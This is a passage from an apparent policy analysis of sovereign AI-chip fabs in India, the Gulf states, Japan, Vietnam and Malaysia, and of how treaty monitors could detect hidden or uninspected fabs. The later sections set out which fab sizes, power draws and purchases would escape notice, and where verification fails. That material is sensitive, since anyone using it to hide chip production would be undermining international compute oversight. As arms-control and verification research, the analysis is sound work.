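| SMIC | 7nm without EUV | Chinese, and under American sanctions |

Samsung licensed its 14nm process to GlobalFoundries in 2014, when both wanted more customers for it, and it might consider licensing an older process again. But GlobalFoundries already had a modern fab and thousands of experienced engineers. Intel has closer ties to Tata. In December 2025 the two agreed to explore making and packaging Intel products in India, but they announced no process licence.

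IBM signed a memorandum with the India Semiconductor Mission in 2023, and it has already licensed advanced technology to a newcomer, Rapidus. But Semicon 2.0 requires a production-grade process, and IBM's would not qualify until someone had used it to make chips in volume. SMIC seems the least likely source of a license, because India restricts Chinese investment and the two countries' soldiers fought on their border in 2020.

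SMIC's history gives a rough idea of how fast a chipmaker can advance without a licensor. It began 28nm production in 2015, reached 14nm in 2019 and was making 7nm chips by 2022. If Tata started 28nm production in 2029 and advanced at the same speed, it would reach 7nm in 2036. A good licensor or much better AI engineers could shorten that. But Tata could also take longer, because SMIC had 15 years of manufacturing experience before it made its first 28nm chips.

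The subsidy rules are also a poor fit for NITI Aayog's proposal. A fab for strategic needs might use a few thousand wafers a month, but a silicon fab has to be at least ten times that size to qualify for the 40% subsidy. A small 7nm line would need money from another source, such as the research part of Semicon 2.0, which pays up to 75% of a project's cost. A large one would need commercial customers willing to leave TSMC or Samsung for an untested foundry.

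### Indian designs, foreign fabs

India is much stronger in design. It has about 20% of the world's chip designers, according to NITI Aayog, and many of them work in India for companies such as AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Vaishnaw has said that Indian engineers already help design 2nm and 3nm chips, Indian Infrastructure reports. But the foreign companies own those designs, and foreign fabs make the chips.

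Indian companies' own designs are usually simpler. The government has given 105 start-ups and small companies access to design software and paid 24 of them a total of $83 million, or about $3.5 million each. NITI Aayog estimates that setting up a company able to design advanced smartphone chips can cost several hundred million dollars. The supported firms work on cameras, drones, satellite communications and smart meters, along with some AI systems. According to PIB's paper, Indian institutions had completed 211 designs by April 2026, but only seven had been successfully manufactured, some of them at 12nm. India has no 12nm fab, so the 12nm chips must have been made abroad.

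The Shakti processor, designed by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, shows how much the fab matters. In 2018 Intel made a 22nm version that ran at about 350 MHz. The state fab in Mohali made a 180nm version that ran at about 70 MHz.

More ambitious Indian chips have also depended on foreign fabs. In 2023 C-DAC, the government's centre for advanced computing, described AUM, a 96-core supercomputer processor with high-bandwidth memory, designed for TSMC's 5nm process. Krutrim, an AI company, announced a family of accelerators called Bodhi in 2024 and aimed to have the first ready in 2026. There seems to be no public evidence that AUM or any Bodhi chip is in volume production. Netrasemi, a start-up in Kerala, uses TSMC's 12nm process for smaller chips that run AI models in cameras and other devices.

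Dholera could eventually make some chips of this smaller kind, especially those that use 8-bit arithmetic and ordinary memory. An Indian company would still need TSMC, Samsung or Intel to make a competitive data-centre accelerator, and would have to compete with Nvidia for wafers, HBM and packaging.

Semicon 2.0 is meant to bring more chip designs under Indian control. For chips with defence or other strategic uses, C-DAC will co-own the intellectual property with the company that designs them. Kotasthane (2026), in *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right*, sees this as a hedge against export controls but thinks it will deter venture capitalists, who want companies to own their technology outright. Under the scheme, intellectual property from commercial designs also stays in India, though start-ups' investors often want it moved to places such as Delaware or Singapore.

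Owning a design offers limited protection. Russia's MCST owned the Elbrus, but TSMC stopped making it. Indian designers also rely on design software mostly from American companies, which the India Semiconductor Mission provides under the vendors' terms. The United States briefly restricted sales of such software to China in 2025, so it could do the same to India. Co-ownership would be most useful if India had its own fab that could make the chip.

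### Autonomy with allied machines

India has good reasons to want such a fab. According to NITI Aayog, imports meet 90–95% of the country's demand for chips and cost almost $150 billion between the 2017 and 2025 financial years. India's weapons also contain many foreign chips. Kotasthane points out that India described the goal of Semicon 1.0 as a "sustainable" industry, while it describes the new programme in terms of self-reliance, national security and sovereign technologies.

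India has also been refused technology before. In the 1980s the United States wouldn't sell it the supercomputer it wanted, so the Indian government founded C-DAC in 1988 to build one. C-DAC succeeded within three years, but its machine used British processors. In 1993 Russia, under American pressure, backed out of transferring the technology for a rocket engine, and India didn't successfully fly its own version until 2014. India built its own technology in both cases, but did so much faster when it could import the hardest parts.

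More recent American policy has given India further reasons to worry. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped most countries, including India, at roughly 50,000 advanced AI chips over two years without special permission. That August the Trump administration added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. It dropped the tariff in February 2026, the same month India joined Pax Silica.

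For now, India is seeking security through closer ties with the allies. It is already a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and NITI Aayog wants it to become a trusted long-term partner of the United States, Japan, the European Union and South Korea. In return, India would seek guaranteed access to DUV and EUV machines and their servicing, and clauses in its agreements to keep supplies coming during a political crisis.

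Such clauses might help if a supplier wanted to give another customer priority. They would help much less against an export ban, because ASML can't ship a machine if Dutch law forbids it, whatever its contract with Tata says. A treaty would give India more protection, but a government alarmed enough to cut off an Indian fab might break the treaty.

The other way to prepare for a cut-off is to make chipmaking machines at home. Semicon 2.0 will pay 30% of the cost of research centres for chipmaking equipment and of plants for materials such as masks, resists and gases, according to the India Semiconductor Mission's *machines and materials*. The minimum investment for an equipment research centre is Rs 300 crore, a little over $30 million, whereas ASML spends more than €4 billion a year on research and development.

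These subsidies may do more to attract foreign toolmakers than to replace them. Applied Materials and Lam Research already employ many engineers in India. In a cut-off, some of those engineers could probably help keep Tata's machines running, an advantage few other newcomers would have. But they would lose access to the foreign factories that make the parts, and India has no lithography company comparable even to Russia's ZNTC. Dholera therefore fails the tools premise, and India is unlikely to have a fab that passes it by 2030.

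Tata also has a lot to lose by defying the allies. Its software company, TCS, earns about half its revenue in North America, and its Jaguar Land Rover cars sell mainly in Europe and the United States. Sanctions on the group could cost it far more than the fab is worth. A state-owned fab would be less vulnerable to sanctions, and would suit a secret or sanctioned AI project better than Dholera.

NITI Aayog recommends something close to that for defence, with secure fabs and packaging lines, isolated networks and closely controlled supply chains. India has handled its nuclear industry similarly. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets only five states keep nuclear weapons. Under its nuclear deal with the United States, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection and kept the other eight out of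 it. In return, it gained access to foreign fuel and reactors. If an AI treaty offered chipmaking tools on similar terms, India might open Dholera to inspectors and keep a defence fab closed.

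## The Gulf states and others that would bring in a foreign chipmaker

Tata will own its fab in India and run it with a licensed process. A state with more money and less industry could instead pay an established chipmaker to build and operate a fab on its soil. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could afford this more easily than most, since Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, alone manages more than $300 billion. Abu Dhabi has already tried this once, with a chipmaker it owned.

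### The fab Abu Dhabi never built

In 2009 the American company AMD spun off its factories as GlobalFoundries. The Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC), owned by the Abu Dhabi government, became the main investor and owned 91% of it by 2011. GlobalFoundries was then one of the few foundries near the leading edge, so Abu Dhabi had money, a modern process and experienced engineers in a single company.

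ATIC announced in May 2011 that construction of a fab in Abu Dhabi would begin the next year and production in 2015 (CIO's *GlobalFoundries to construct Abu Dhabi plant next year*, 2011), but the fab was never built. GlobalFoundries soon postponed the work because of the uncertain world economy (The National's *Chip maker delays plan for factory in capital*). The plan was still on hold in October 2012, when ATIC's chief executive said that scale drives profit in the industry (TradeArabia's *ATIC eyes profit in 2015; UAE plant on hold*, 2012). By January 2014 ATIC was planning to invest up to $10 billion in GlobalFoundries' American plant (Al Arabiya's *Abu Dhabi's ATIC to invest up to 10bn in U.S. chip plant*, 2014).

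The commercial reasoning was sound, because a new line at an existing site can share the engineers and suppliers already there, while the owner of the first fab in a new country has to find them. Abu Dhabi also had little reason in 2012 to fear losing access to chips, and a government with that fear might accept the extra cost. The episode suggests that an owner who wants a good return will build somewhere else, but it doesn't prove that a Gulf fab is impossible.

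The Emirati fund Mubadala has since reduced its stake in GlobalFoundries. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, put the stake at 82% and noted that the company is a major chip supplier to the Pentagon. Mubadala held 73% after a share sale in May 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala capitalizes on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale*. The US government is to take 4% of the company, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal*.

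In October 2026 GlobalFoundries also agreed to supply TSMC with $2 billion worth of silicon interposers for advanced packaging. The deal moves the company closer to the AI chip industry but doesn't give Abu Dhabi any chips. Combs (2026), in *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement*, reports that large-scale production should start in 2028.

Mubadala could still ask GlobalFoundries to build a fab in Abu Dhabi, where its 12nm process would make better AI chips than any that Tata plans to make. But the US government could obstruct the project, because it is GlobalFoundries' home government, a major customer and now a shareholder.

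### The $100 billion talks

In 2024 TSMC and Samsung each discussed building chip factories in the UAE. TSMC's executives talked about a complex of several factories that would rival the company's largest in Taiwan and could cost more than $100 billion, according to The Decoder's *TSMC and Samsung consider building $100B chip factories in UAE*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The UAE would have paid, with the Mubadala fund in a central role. American officials worried that advanced chips would end up in China, so the companies discussed letting the United States oversee production and shipments. A Mubadala spokesman said at the time that the fund had no concrete plans to announce.

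Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that TSMC had raised the idea again with the Trump administration. By December 2026 nobody had announced a fab. According to MEED's *Gulf chip ambitions focus on design over fabs* (2026), all the chip projects in the region were worth $833 million in October, against $1.68 trillion worldwide. Cabral's *What will it take for the UAE to become a semiconductor manufacturing hub?* cites industry estimates that a single advanced fab costs $20 billion to $40 billion. The region's projects together were worth 2% to 4% of that cost.

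TSMC has committed itself to Arizona, where it broke ground on its fifth fab on December 4, 2026, as part of a $265 billion programme, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Even the second fab there won't produce 3nm chips in volume until the second half of 2027. TSMC has a limited number of engineers who can start up a new fab, and the American government would rather have them in Arizona. Getting those engineers is probably a bigger obstacle for the UAE than the cost.

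If the 2024 plan had gone ahead, the UAE would have had some of the best fabs in the world, enough to meet the quality and quantity premises. It would have failed the other two, because the fabs would have needed Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and American overseers would have known how many chips the fabs made and where the chips went. Governments worried about an AI treaty could accept a fab on those terms.

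### Saudi Arabia's chip programmes

Saudi Arabia has announced larger sums than the UAE, but none of its main programmes includes an AI chip fab.

| Programme | What it is meant to do | Who makes the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alat (2024) | Invest $100 billion in electronics and industry by 2030 | No chip fab announced |
| National Semiconductor Hub (2024) | Attract or create 50 chip design companies by 2030 | Foreign foundries |
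| Humain's data centres (2025) | Install 500 megawatts each of Nvidia and AMD systems over five years | Mostly TSMC |
| Humain and Qualcomm (2025) | Develop processors and AI chips, under a non-binding memorandum | Foreign foundries |

Alat belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It named semiconductors as one of its industries at its launch, but its best-known project, with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, is a factory in Riyadh meant to assemble computers and servers. The National Semiconductor Hub concentrates on design and fairly simple chips. Saudi universities and research institutes have clean rooms where students and scientists make devices in small numbers.

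Humain, also owned by the wealth fund, is an AI company that builds data centres and develops models. Its first Nvidia order was for 18,000 GB300 chips, according to Patel and colleagues. Even if the Qualcomm memorandum leads to a Humain-branded chip, TSMC or Samsung would manufacture it, because Qualcomm has no leading-edge fab.

The order of priorities makes sense for a country that wants computing power soon. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, told Cabral that Saudi Arabia had the capital, energy and scale for packaging and for manufacturing related to data centres. Packaging would bring useful skills, but Saudi Arabia would still have to import the dies and memory.

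### Imported chips

Both countries have put most of their effort into buying American accelerators. The UAE's May 2025 deal with the United States allowed it to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to Patel and colleagues. The Emirati AI company G42 would keep 20% and American companies would use the rest. G42 and its American partners would also build a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt.

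Export approvals came more slowly. The United States reportedly cleared the first exports in October 2025. The next month the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, for each of G42 and Humain, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

Even these smaller numbers would matter under a treaty. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. The last column below uses the loosest proposed cap on a training run and assumes, as before, that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

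| Chips in the UAE | Number | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | Time for a run of 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of the full quota | 500,000 | 1.25 million | about 3 weeks |
| G42's share of one year's quota | 100,000 | 250,000 | about 4 months |
| G42's approval of November 2025 | 35,000 | 88,000 | about 11 months |

The United States wants to prevent two kinds of misuse. The first is diversion, in which chips leave the UAE for China. Nvidia has suggested software that would report each chip's location, but Patel and colleagues say someone with physical access could easily fake the reports, and they recommend unannounced inspections. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that checking for diversion was easy because an inspector could count the server racks.

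The other worry is that a hostile customer could rent the chips without moving them. Patel and colleagues propose identity checks on anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power. They admit such checks can fail, since Huawei obtained most of its Ascend dies from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Sacks's method would not detect a hostile renter, because every rack would still be in place.

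These deals give the UAE a stock of chips that depends on American permission. An embargo would end both deliveries and Nvidia's support, and G42 cannot freely resell the chips it has because American export rules still cover them. The UAE's promotion to the close-partner group in July 2026 may reduce the paperwork, but the United States can reverse that promotion.

Imported chips are also easier to monitor. Nvidia knows how many it has shipped, American companies are to operate most of them, and the Emirati government has accepted security conditions to get them. The UAE could still seize the chips on its territory. If it took a full year's quota, it could reach the loosest cap within weeks, long before a Gulf fab could produce anything.

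The import deals also weaken the case for building a fab. At roughly $40,000 a chip, G42's annual share would cost $4 billion, so the price of one advanced fab would cover five to ten years of purchases. A Gulf ruler would have much more reason to want a fab after losing access to Nvidia's chips, but by then the allied governments would probably be withholding chipmaking machines too.

### Water, power, people and war

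Water is probably the least serious obstacle, though it is the one people mention most often. A large fab can use about 38,000 cubic metres (10 million US gallons) a day. The Taweelah desalination plant in Abu Dhabi can produce more than 900,000 cubic metres a day, so the fab would use about 4% of its output. At Taweelah's contract price of roughly $0.49 per cubic metre, that would cost about $7 million a year. The fab would have to purify the water much further, as fabs do everywhere.

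Electricity is one of the Gulf states' strengths. All of TSMC used an average of about 3 gigawatts in 2024, less than the planned Abu Dhabi campus alone would use. But a fab needs an unusually steady supply, because a dip lasting a fraction of a second can ruin wafers.

Experienced staff would be harder to find. The UAE could recruit them abroad, as it does for most other jobs; foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of its population. But this would work only while their home governments allowed it. In a dispute, the United States could bar its citizens from working at the fab, and Taiwan or South Korea could press their engineers to leave. The fab would lose its staff at the same time as its spare parts, and few Emiratis would have the experience to take over.

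Suppliers are a related difficulty. Bob Johnson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Cabral that a new chipmaking centre needs agreements with hundreds of companies besides the chipmaker. The Gulf has good ports and airports for importing chemicals and parts, but the fab would need large stocks in case shipments stopped.

A fab in the Gulf could be attacked. Amazon said drones damaged two of its data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, during the war with Iran. A fab would be harder to restore than a data centre, whose operator can move its work elsewhere and install new servers. The fab's owner might wait a year or more for replacement scanners and then have to qualify the line again. TSMC already has most of its fabs in Taiwan, which might be attacked, so it has little reason to build in another place that might be.

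Estimates of how long the UAE would need vary widely. Soliman and Mark Feathers, who works for the software company Epicor, gave Cabral estimates of five to seven years or more, though Feathers's applied only "under optimal conditions". Mario Morales of IDC expected it to take more than a decade to establish anything meaningful.

### What Rapidus has needed

Japan's Rapidus offers a way to check those estimates because it is trying to build a leading-edge fab from scratch with almost every advantage a newcomer could have. Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other large Japanese companies founded it in 2022, and its fab is in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido.

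| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Partnership with IBM on its 2nm process |
| September 2023 | Construction begins |
| December 2024 | First EUV scanner arrives |
| April 2025 | First EUV exposure |
| July 2025 | First working 2nm transistors |
| October 2027 to March 2028 | Standard chips planned |
| April 2028 to March 2029, or later | High-performance AI chips planned |

Rapidus got its process from IBM. It sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024, and about 80 of them later returned to Chitose to transfer the process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026). IBM also agreed to supply advanced packaging technology (IBM, 2024). Imec, a Belgian research institute with its own pilot line, has worked with Rapidus since 2023 and is helping it prepare for 1.4nm.

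Allied toolmakers delivered quickly too. By June 2025 Rapidus had connected more than 200 machines, according to DQIndia's *Rapidus achieves significant milestone with prototyping of 2nm GAA transistors*. Fortune (2024) reported that the builder, Kajima, put the schedule ahead of cost and planned to employ as many as 4,500 construction workers. A Gulf state could probably match the construction, since it has plenty of experience building large projects quickly with foreign labour.

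The public cost is already far above the $6 billion that NITI Aayog cited. Research aid reached 2.354 trillion yen in April 2026, according to Arab News' *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). In June the government's shareholding rose to 250 billion yen (Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026)). Japan's three largest banks plan to lend about 2 trillion yen more, and the government will guarantee around 80% of it, as Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* reports. Adding these up:

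2.354 + 0.25 + (0.8 × 2) ≈ 4.2 trillion yen, or about $26 billion

Rapidus expects to invest a total of 7 trillion yen (about $44 billion), according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Mubadala could pay that, though it would be a large bet on one company.

Even with all this help, Rapidus has not found 2nm easy. Its transistors are gate-all-around, meaning the gate surrounds the channel on every side. In July 2025 individual transistors performed as expected. The next step was SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, which usually needs six well-matched transistors for each bit. An H100's main on-chip cache holds about 400 million bits, so a process that makes good single transistors can still be far from making a processor. Reports in November 2026 said that Rapidus had missed a summer milestone for SRAM and that yields were rising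 slowly. That month, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) described the problem as a threat to the 2027 target.

On December 3, 2026, Rapidus postponed its most advanced chips. It still plans to start making standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots, between October 2027 and March 2028. Chips for AI data centres will follow in the next financial year or later (Faisal, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, 2026). The company says customers' rising demands have slowed work on the design rules and models those customers need. This is plausible, but the trouble with SRAM and yield may also have contributed. 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026) notes that the industry doubts Rapidus's ambitions because TSMC took decades to refine its processes.

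A new company with IBM's process, prompt deliveries from ASML and a supportive government will need at least six years from its founding to make AI chips in volume. If the UAE founded a similar company in early 2027 and kept the same pace, it would have its first AI chips in 2033. That fits the shorter estimates for the UAE, but it is optimistic because Rapidus could hire from Japan's existing chip industry and buy resist, masks and many machines from Japanese companies.

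A new chipmaker could fail commercially and still make enough AI chips to worry treaty negotiators. Rapidus plans to open with about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within a year. At 6,000 wafers a month, it would make about 86,000 working H100-sized dies a year with a yield of only 2%, or almost 2 million with a good yield of 45%. Each die would also be more powerful than an H100's, because Rapidus's 2nm process is several generations newer. A fab with a 2% yield would be little threat to TSMC's business, but it could supply most of the dies for a training run at the loosest cap, if its owner could get high-bandwidth memory.

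Rapidus still depends on foreign tools, because its scanners come from the Netherlands and many of its other machines come from the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, the Japanese government can veto the company's major decisions and can convert its shares into a stake of about 60% if the company does badly. These powers give the government firm control of the company, but not of the foreign supplies its fab needs.

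### Vietnam and Malaysia

Viettel, a telecoms and arms company owned by Vietnam's Ministry of Defence, broke ground on the country's first fab near Hanoi in January 2026. It plans trial production by the end of 2027 and expects to keep improving the process until 2030. The fab will reportedly use a 32nm process, which fits about three-quarters as much circuitry into the same area as 28nm. Viettel doesn't seem to have named the company that will supply the process. Vietnam has capped its subsidy for the fab at 10 trillion dong (about $400 million), so it will probably be much smaller than Tata's. The fab's military owner might be reluctant to admit inspectors, but a 32nm fab would normally need a Dutch licence for its scanners.

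Malaysia has a much older chip industry, which specialises in packaging and testing. Its most relevant local fab, SilTerra, uses 200mm wafers and processes of about 110nm and coarser. In 2024 the government promised at least 25 billion ringgit ($5.3 billion) in support under a national strategy to move into chip design and more advanced manufacturing, but it has named no partner, node or opening date for a leading-edge fab. In 2025 it agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training, and hoped to have Malaysian-designed chips within five to ten years. A local company, SkyeChip, has already designed a 7nm AI processor for small devices, but no fab in Malaysia could make it. Intel's advanced packaging plant in Penang may prove more important to AI than any Malaysian fab, though Intel controls it.

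### Who controls a foreign chipmaker's fab

A host government could quickly nationalise a foreign fab, but running it afterwards would be much harder. TSMC's engineers in Taiwan develop its processes, and their colleagues abroad depend on them for improvements and for help with difficult faults. TSMC's head office in Taiwan also deals with customers and toolmakers. Taiwan's government reviews TSMC's large foreign investments and wants the company's newest processes to stay in Taiwan. South Korea similarly requires approval before Samsung can transfer its most important chip technology abroad.

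The Korean memory fabs in China are a useful precedent. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. For years the United States let both import American equipment without individual licences, but at the end of 2025 it replaced that privilege with annual approvals. China had no say in this, although it hosts the fabs and has a larger toolmaking industry than any Gulf state.

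Among possible hosts in the Middle East, Israel would have the best chance of keeping a seized fab going. Intel has been in the country since 1974 and makes 7nm-class chips in Kiryat Gat. Israel also has thousands of experienced chip engineers and several makers of measuring and inspection tools. But it has no lithography company, and Intel's process engineers are mostly in the United States. Israel also depends on the United States for weapons, which gives the American government leverage unrelated to chips.

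A foreign owner can still lose control of a plant, as happened at Nexperia's plant in China. When the Dutch head office stopped sending it wafers in October 2025, the local managers rejected the head office's authority, turned to Chinese suppliers and kept the plant running. But the plant packages simple chips, and the managers could buy suitable wafers from other companies in China. The managers of a seized TSMC fab in Abu Dhabi would have no domestic source of scanner parts, resist or masks.

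The host would still get whatever chips were in the building. A fab that processed 25,000 wafers a month and had two weeks of finished wafers in store would hold about 340,000 working dies the size of an H100's, assuming a 45% yield. The host would need imported high-bandwidth memory to turn them into modern accelerators.

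## Whether a chip factory could run unseen or uninspected

A government worried about unmonitored chips might not know that a fab exists, or it might know where the fab is but the host state refuses to admit inspectors. Finding a hidden fab is mainly a job for intelligence agencies. If a known fab is uninspected, outsiders have to estimate what it makes from what they can see and from what its suppliers have sold it.

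### How visible a fab is

A large modern fab is about as hard to hide as an airport, but a small line running an old process is much less conspicuous. The table compares a 28nm fab the size of Tata's with a 130nm line that processes 5,000 of the smaller 200mm wafers a month. The figures are rough, and the small line's electricity and water use are estimated by scaling by wafer area.

| Sign | 300mm fab, 50,000 wafers a month | 200mm line, 5,000 wafers a month |
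|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $11 billion | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Construction | Four to five years, thousands of builders | One industrial building of ordinary size |
| Electricity | 50–110 megawatts | 2–5 megawatts |
| Water | Up to 38,000 cubic metres a day | Up to 1,700 cubic metres a day |
| Lithography machines | Eight or nine immersion scanners and about 20 simpler ones | About two |
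| Other large machines | Around 1,000 | 100 or more |
| Staff | A couple of thousand | A few hundred |
| Customers | Dozens of companies | Perhaps one |

The electricity estimate starts from TSMC, which used an average of about 3 gigawatts in 2024 and could process roughly 17 million wafers a year. That is about 1,500 kilowatt-hours per wafer. A 28nm wafer goes through fewer steps than TSMC's most advanced ones, so it may need only half as much. The small line probably uses more electricity per wafer than a large factory making the same chips, because a clean room's air systems run however few wafers pass through.

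Electricity and water use would reveal the large fab but not the small one, since many ordinary factories also use 5 megawatts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that satellite images of a building's size, heat and security can suggest a uranium enrichment plant but rarely prove anything by themselves. A small fab would look even less distinctive than an enrichment plant.

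Machines and people are better clues to a hidden factory. Few companies make the tools that even a small production line needs, and their sales records should reveal the buyer if their governments belong to an agreement. Skilled staff are also scarce, and Harack and colleagues' point that known production uses up money and skilled people applies most strongly in a country with few chip engineers.

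Chemical shipments would be a moderately useful sign of a hidden fab. A fab has to reorder photoresist regularly, but many laboratories and small manufacturers also buy resist for older processes, and a small production line's orders would be hard to tell from theirs.

### What a small fab could make

A fab as small and old as the 130nm line is a concern only under the strictest kind of treaty. A year's output of M40-type training chips from that line, equivalent to 80 to 370 H100s, would be enough to reach the strictest proposed cap, 10^24 operations, in a year-long run. Reaching 10^25 would take two to ten years of production.

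A small 28nm line is more worrying. The cards for a run of 10^25 operations would take about 2,200 wafers, which a well-run line processing 300 wafers a month could make in about seven months. One immersion scanner, at 100 exposures an hour, could print the 12 finest layers on all of them in 11 days. Monitors would therefore have to know where each of the world's immersion scanners is, including those that fabs have retired or resold, because an approximate count could miss one.

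Tracing sales of immersion scanners should be feasible while so few companies make them. It would fail against a state that built its own machine for fine patterns, such as a fast electron-beam writer or the EUV machine Russia has proposed, because there would be no sale to trace.

The data centre could be easier to find than the fab, because chips made with old technology use so much electricity. Chips made at 130nm with the combined computing power of 80 H100s would draw about 23 megawatts, at least four times as much as the production line that made them. The M40-type cards needed for a run of 10^25 operations would draw 28 megawatts.

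Experts disagree about whether outsiders would notice a data centre of that size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and think searching for data centres may work above 50,000 AI chips. They would rather track the chips from the fab onwards, partly because AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. At the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that OpenAI's fleet uses, the two thresholds are about 11 and 55 megawatts, and the 28-megawatt data centre falls between them.

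### How inspectors found hidden nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have looked for secret factories for decades, with mixed results. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities while those safeguards were in force, without the agency noticing. Some of Iraq's secret work took place in buildings next to declared ones.

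The standard safeguards gave inspectors little power to look beyond declared sites. Historians of the negotiations suggest this was because negotiators thought most states would find it too difficult to build a complete nuclear fuel cycle alone, and that intelligence agencies would catch any that tried, and because far-reaching access seemed politically unacceptable. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, the agency drew up a fuller protocol that lets inspectors visit suspect sites. No state is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under that protocol, though few seem to have tried.

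Leaving hidden fabs out of an AI treaty because fabs are too hard to build would repeat the assumption that negotiators first made about uranium. That assumption is better for leading-edge chips than it was for uranium, because the supply chain is much more concentrated, but it is a poor assumption for 130nm chips.

Tips have mattered more than routine inspections in finding undeclared nuclear facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War. A chip inspectorate would probably depend on tips even more, because it would lack one of the nuclear inspectors' best tools, which is collecting the distinctive uranium particles that enrichment plants scatter nearby.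 Fabs release fluorinated gases that linger in the atmosphere, but so do display factories and aluminium smelters, and tracing those gases to one small fab would be very difficult.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways of learning from people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three could start quickly because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. A large fab has more potential sources than an AI project. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, whereas a fab like Tata's needs a couple of thousand workers, plus visiting engineers from its suppliers. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce how many people AI development involves. The same could happen in fabs if AI took over much of the process engineering.

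### Estimating the output of an uninspected fab

Most of the fabs under construction or planned outside China are public knowledge, so refusal of inspections is a likelier problem than secrecy. Outsiders would then have to estimate each part of a simple product:

AI output = wafers processed × share used for AI × working chips per wafer × speed of each chip

Toolmakers' records would allow a fairly good estimate of how many wafers a fab can process. If they show nine immersion scanners, each making 72,000 exposures a month, and each wafer needs 12 such exposures, the fab can process about 54,000 wafers a month. Faster scanners would raise that figure, but other machines would then probably become the limit. Electricity use gives a second estimate, but only to within a factor of about two, because the energy per wafer is uncertain and a fab uses a lot of power even when partly idle.

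The other parts are much harder to estimate from outside. The ranges below are for a 28nm fab of Dholera's size.

| Unknown | Best outside evidence | Plausible range | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | Scanner sales, electricity use | 35,000–60,000 | Less than 2-fold |
| Share used for AI | Chips sold to other customers | 0–100% | No useful minimum |
| Defects per square centimetre | Quality of the chips it sells | 0.1–0.5 | 4-fold for small dies, 11-fold for large ones |
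| Chip design | Teardown of one of the chips | Like the M40 or like Google's first TPU | 17-fold |

Outsiders can therefore estimate the most AI computing power the fab could produce, but they can't tell whether it makes any AI chips at all. The maximum is about 3.6 million H100-equivalents a year, if the fab made only inference chips like Google's first TPU. Its scanners and electricity use would look the same if it made only car chips.

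Monitors can narrow the range if car and appliance makers report what they buy. They can then subtract those wafers from the fab's capacity and ask what happened to the rest. This works only for large amounts. The 2,200 wafers needed for a run of 10^25 operations are less than 0.4% of what the fab processes in a year. A 10% error in an outside estimate would be 60,000 wafers, 27 times as many as the run needs.

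The loosest proposed cap, 10^27 operations, is easier to police because making enough M40-type cards for a run of that size would take about 37% of the fab's wafers for a year, and ordinary customers would notice the shortage. But a much better training chip could cut the share to about 4%, which an outside estimate could easily miss.

Memory purchases would help reveal a secret factory in some cases. The three main HBM makers could report every sale, but M40-type cards use ordinary graphics memory. The 110,000 cards for a run of 10^25 operations would carry about 1.3 million gigabytes, the same amount as 80,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Nobody tracking the world memory market would notice an order of that size. The 11 million cards for the loosest cap would need the memory of about 8 million such laptops, and memory makers would probably want to know who was buying it.

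### What inspectors would add

Inspectors could learn most of what they need from the masks a fab prints from, which show which chips it is making, and from its records, which show how many wafers it started and how many chips worked. An expert with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally takes several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail, and that many employees would know about it.

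*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes tracking each chip from the fab to its owner. Monitors might film key machines continuously, as nuclear inspectors do, then check wafers and dies as they move between the fab, the packaging plant and the buyer. If any went missing, the last holder would be held responsible. A register would record each chip's final owner.

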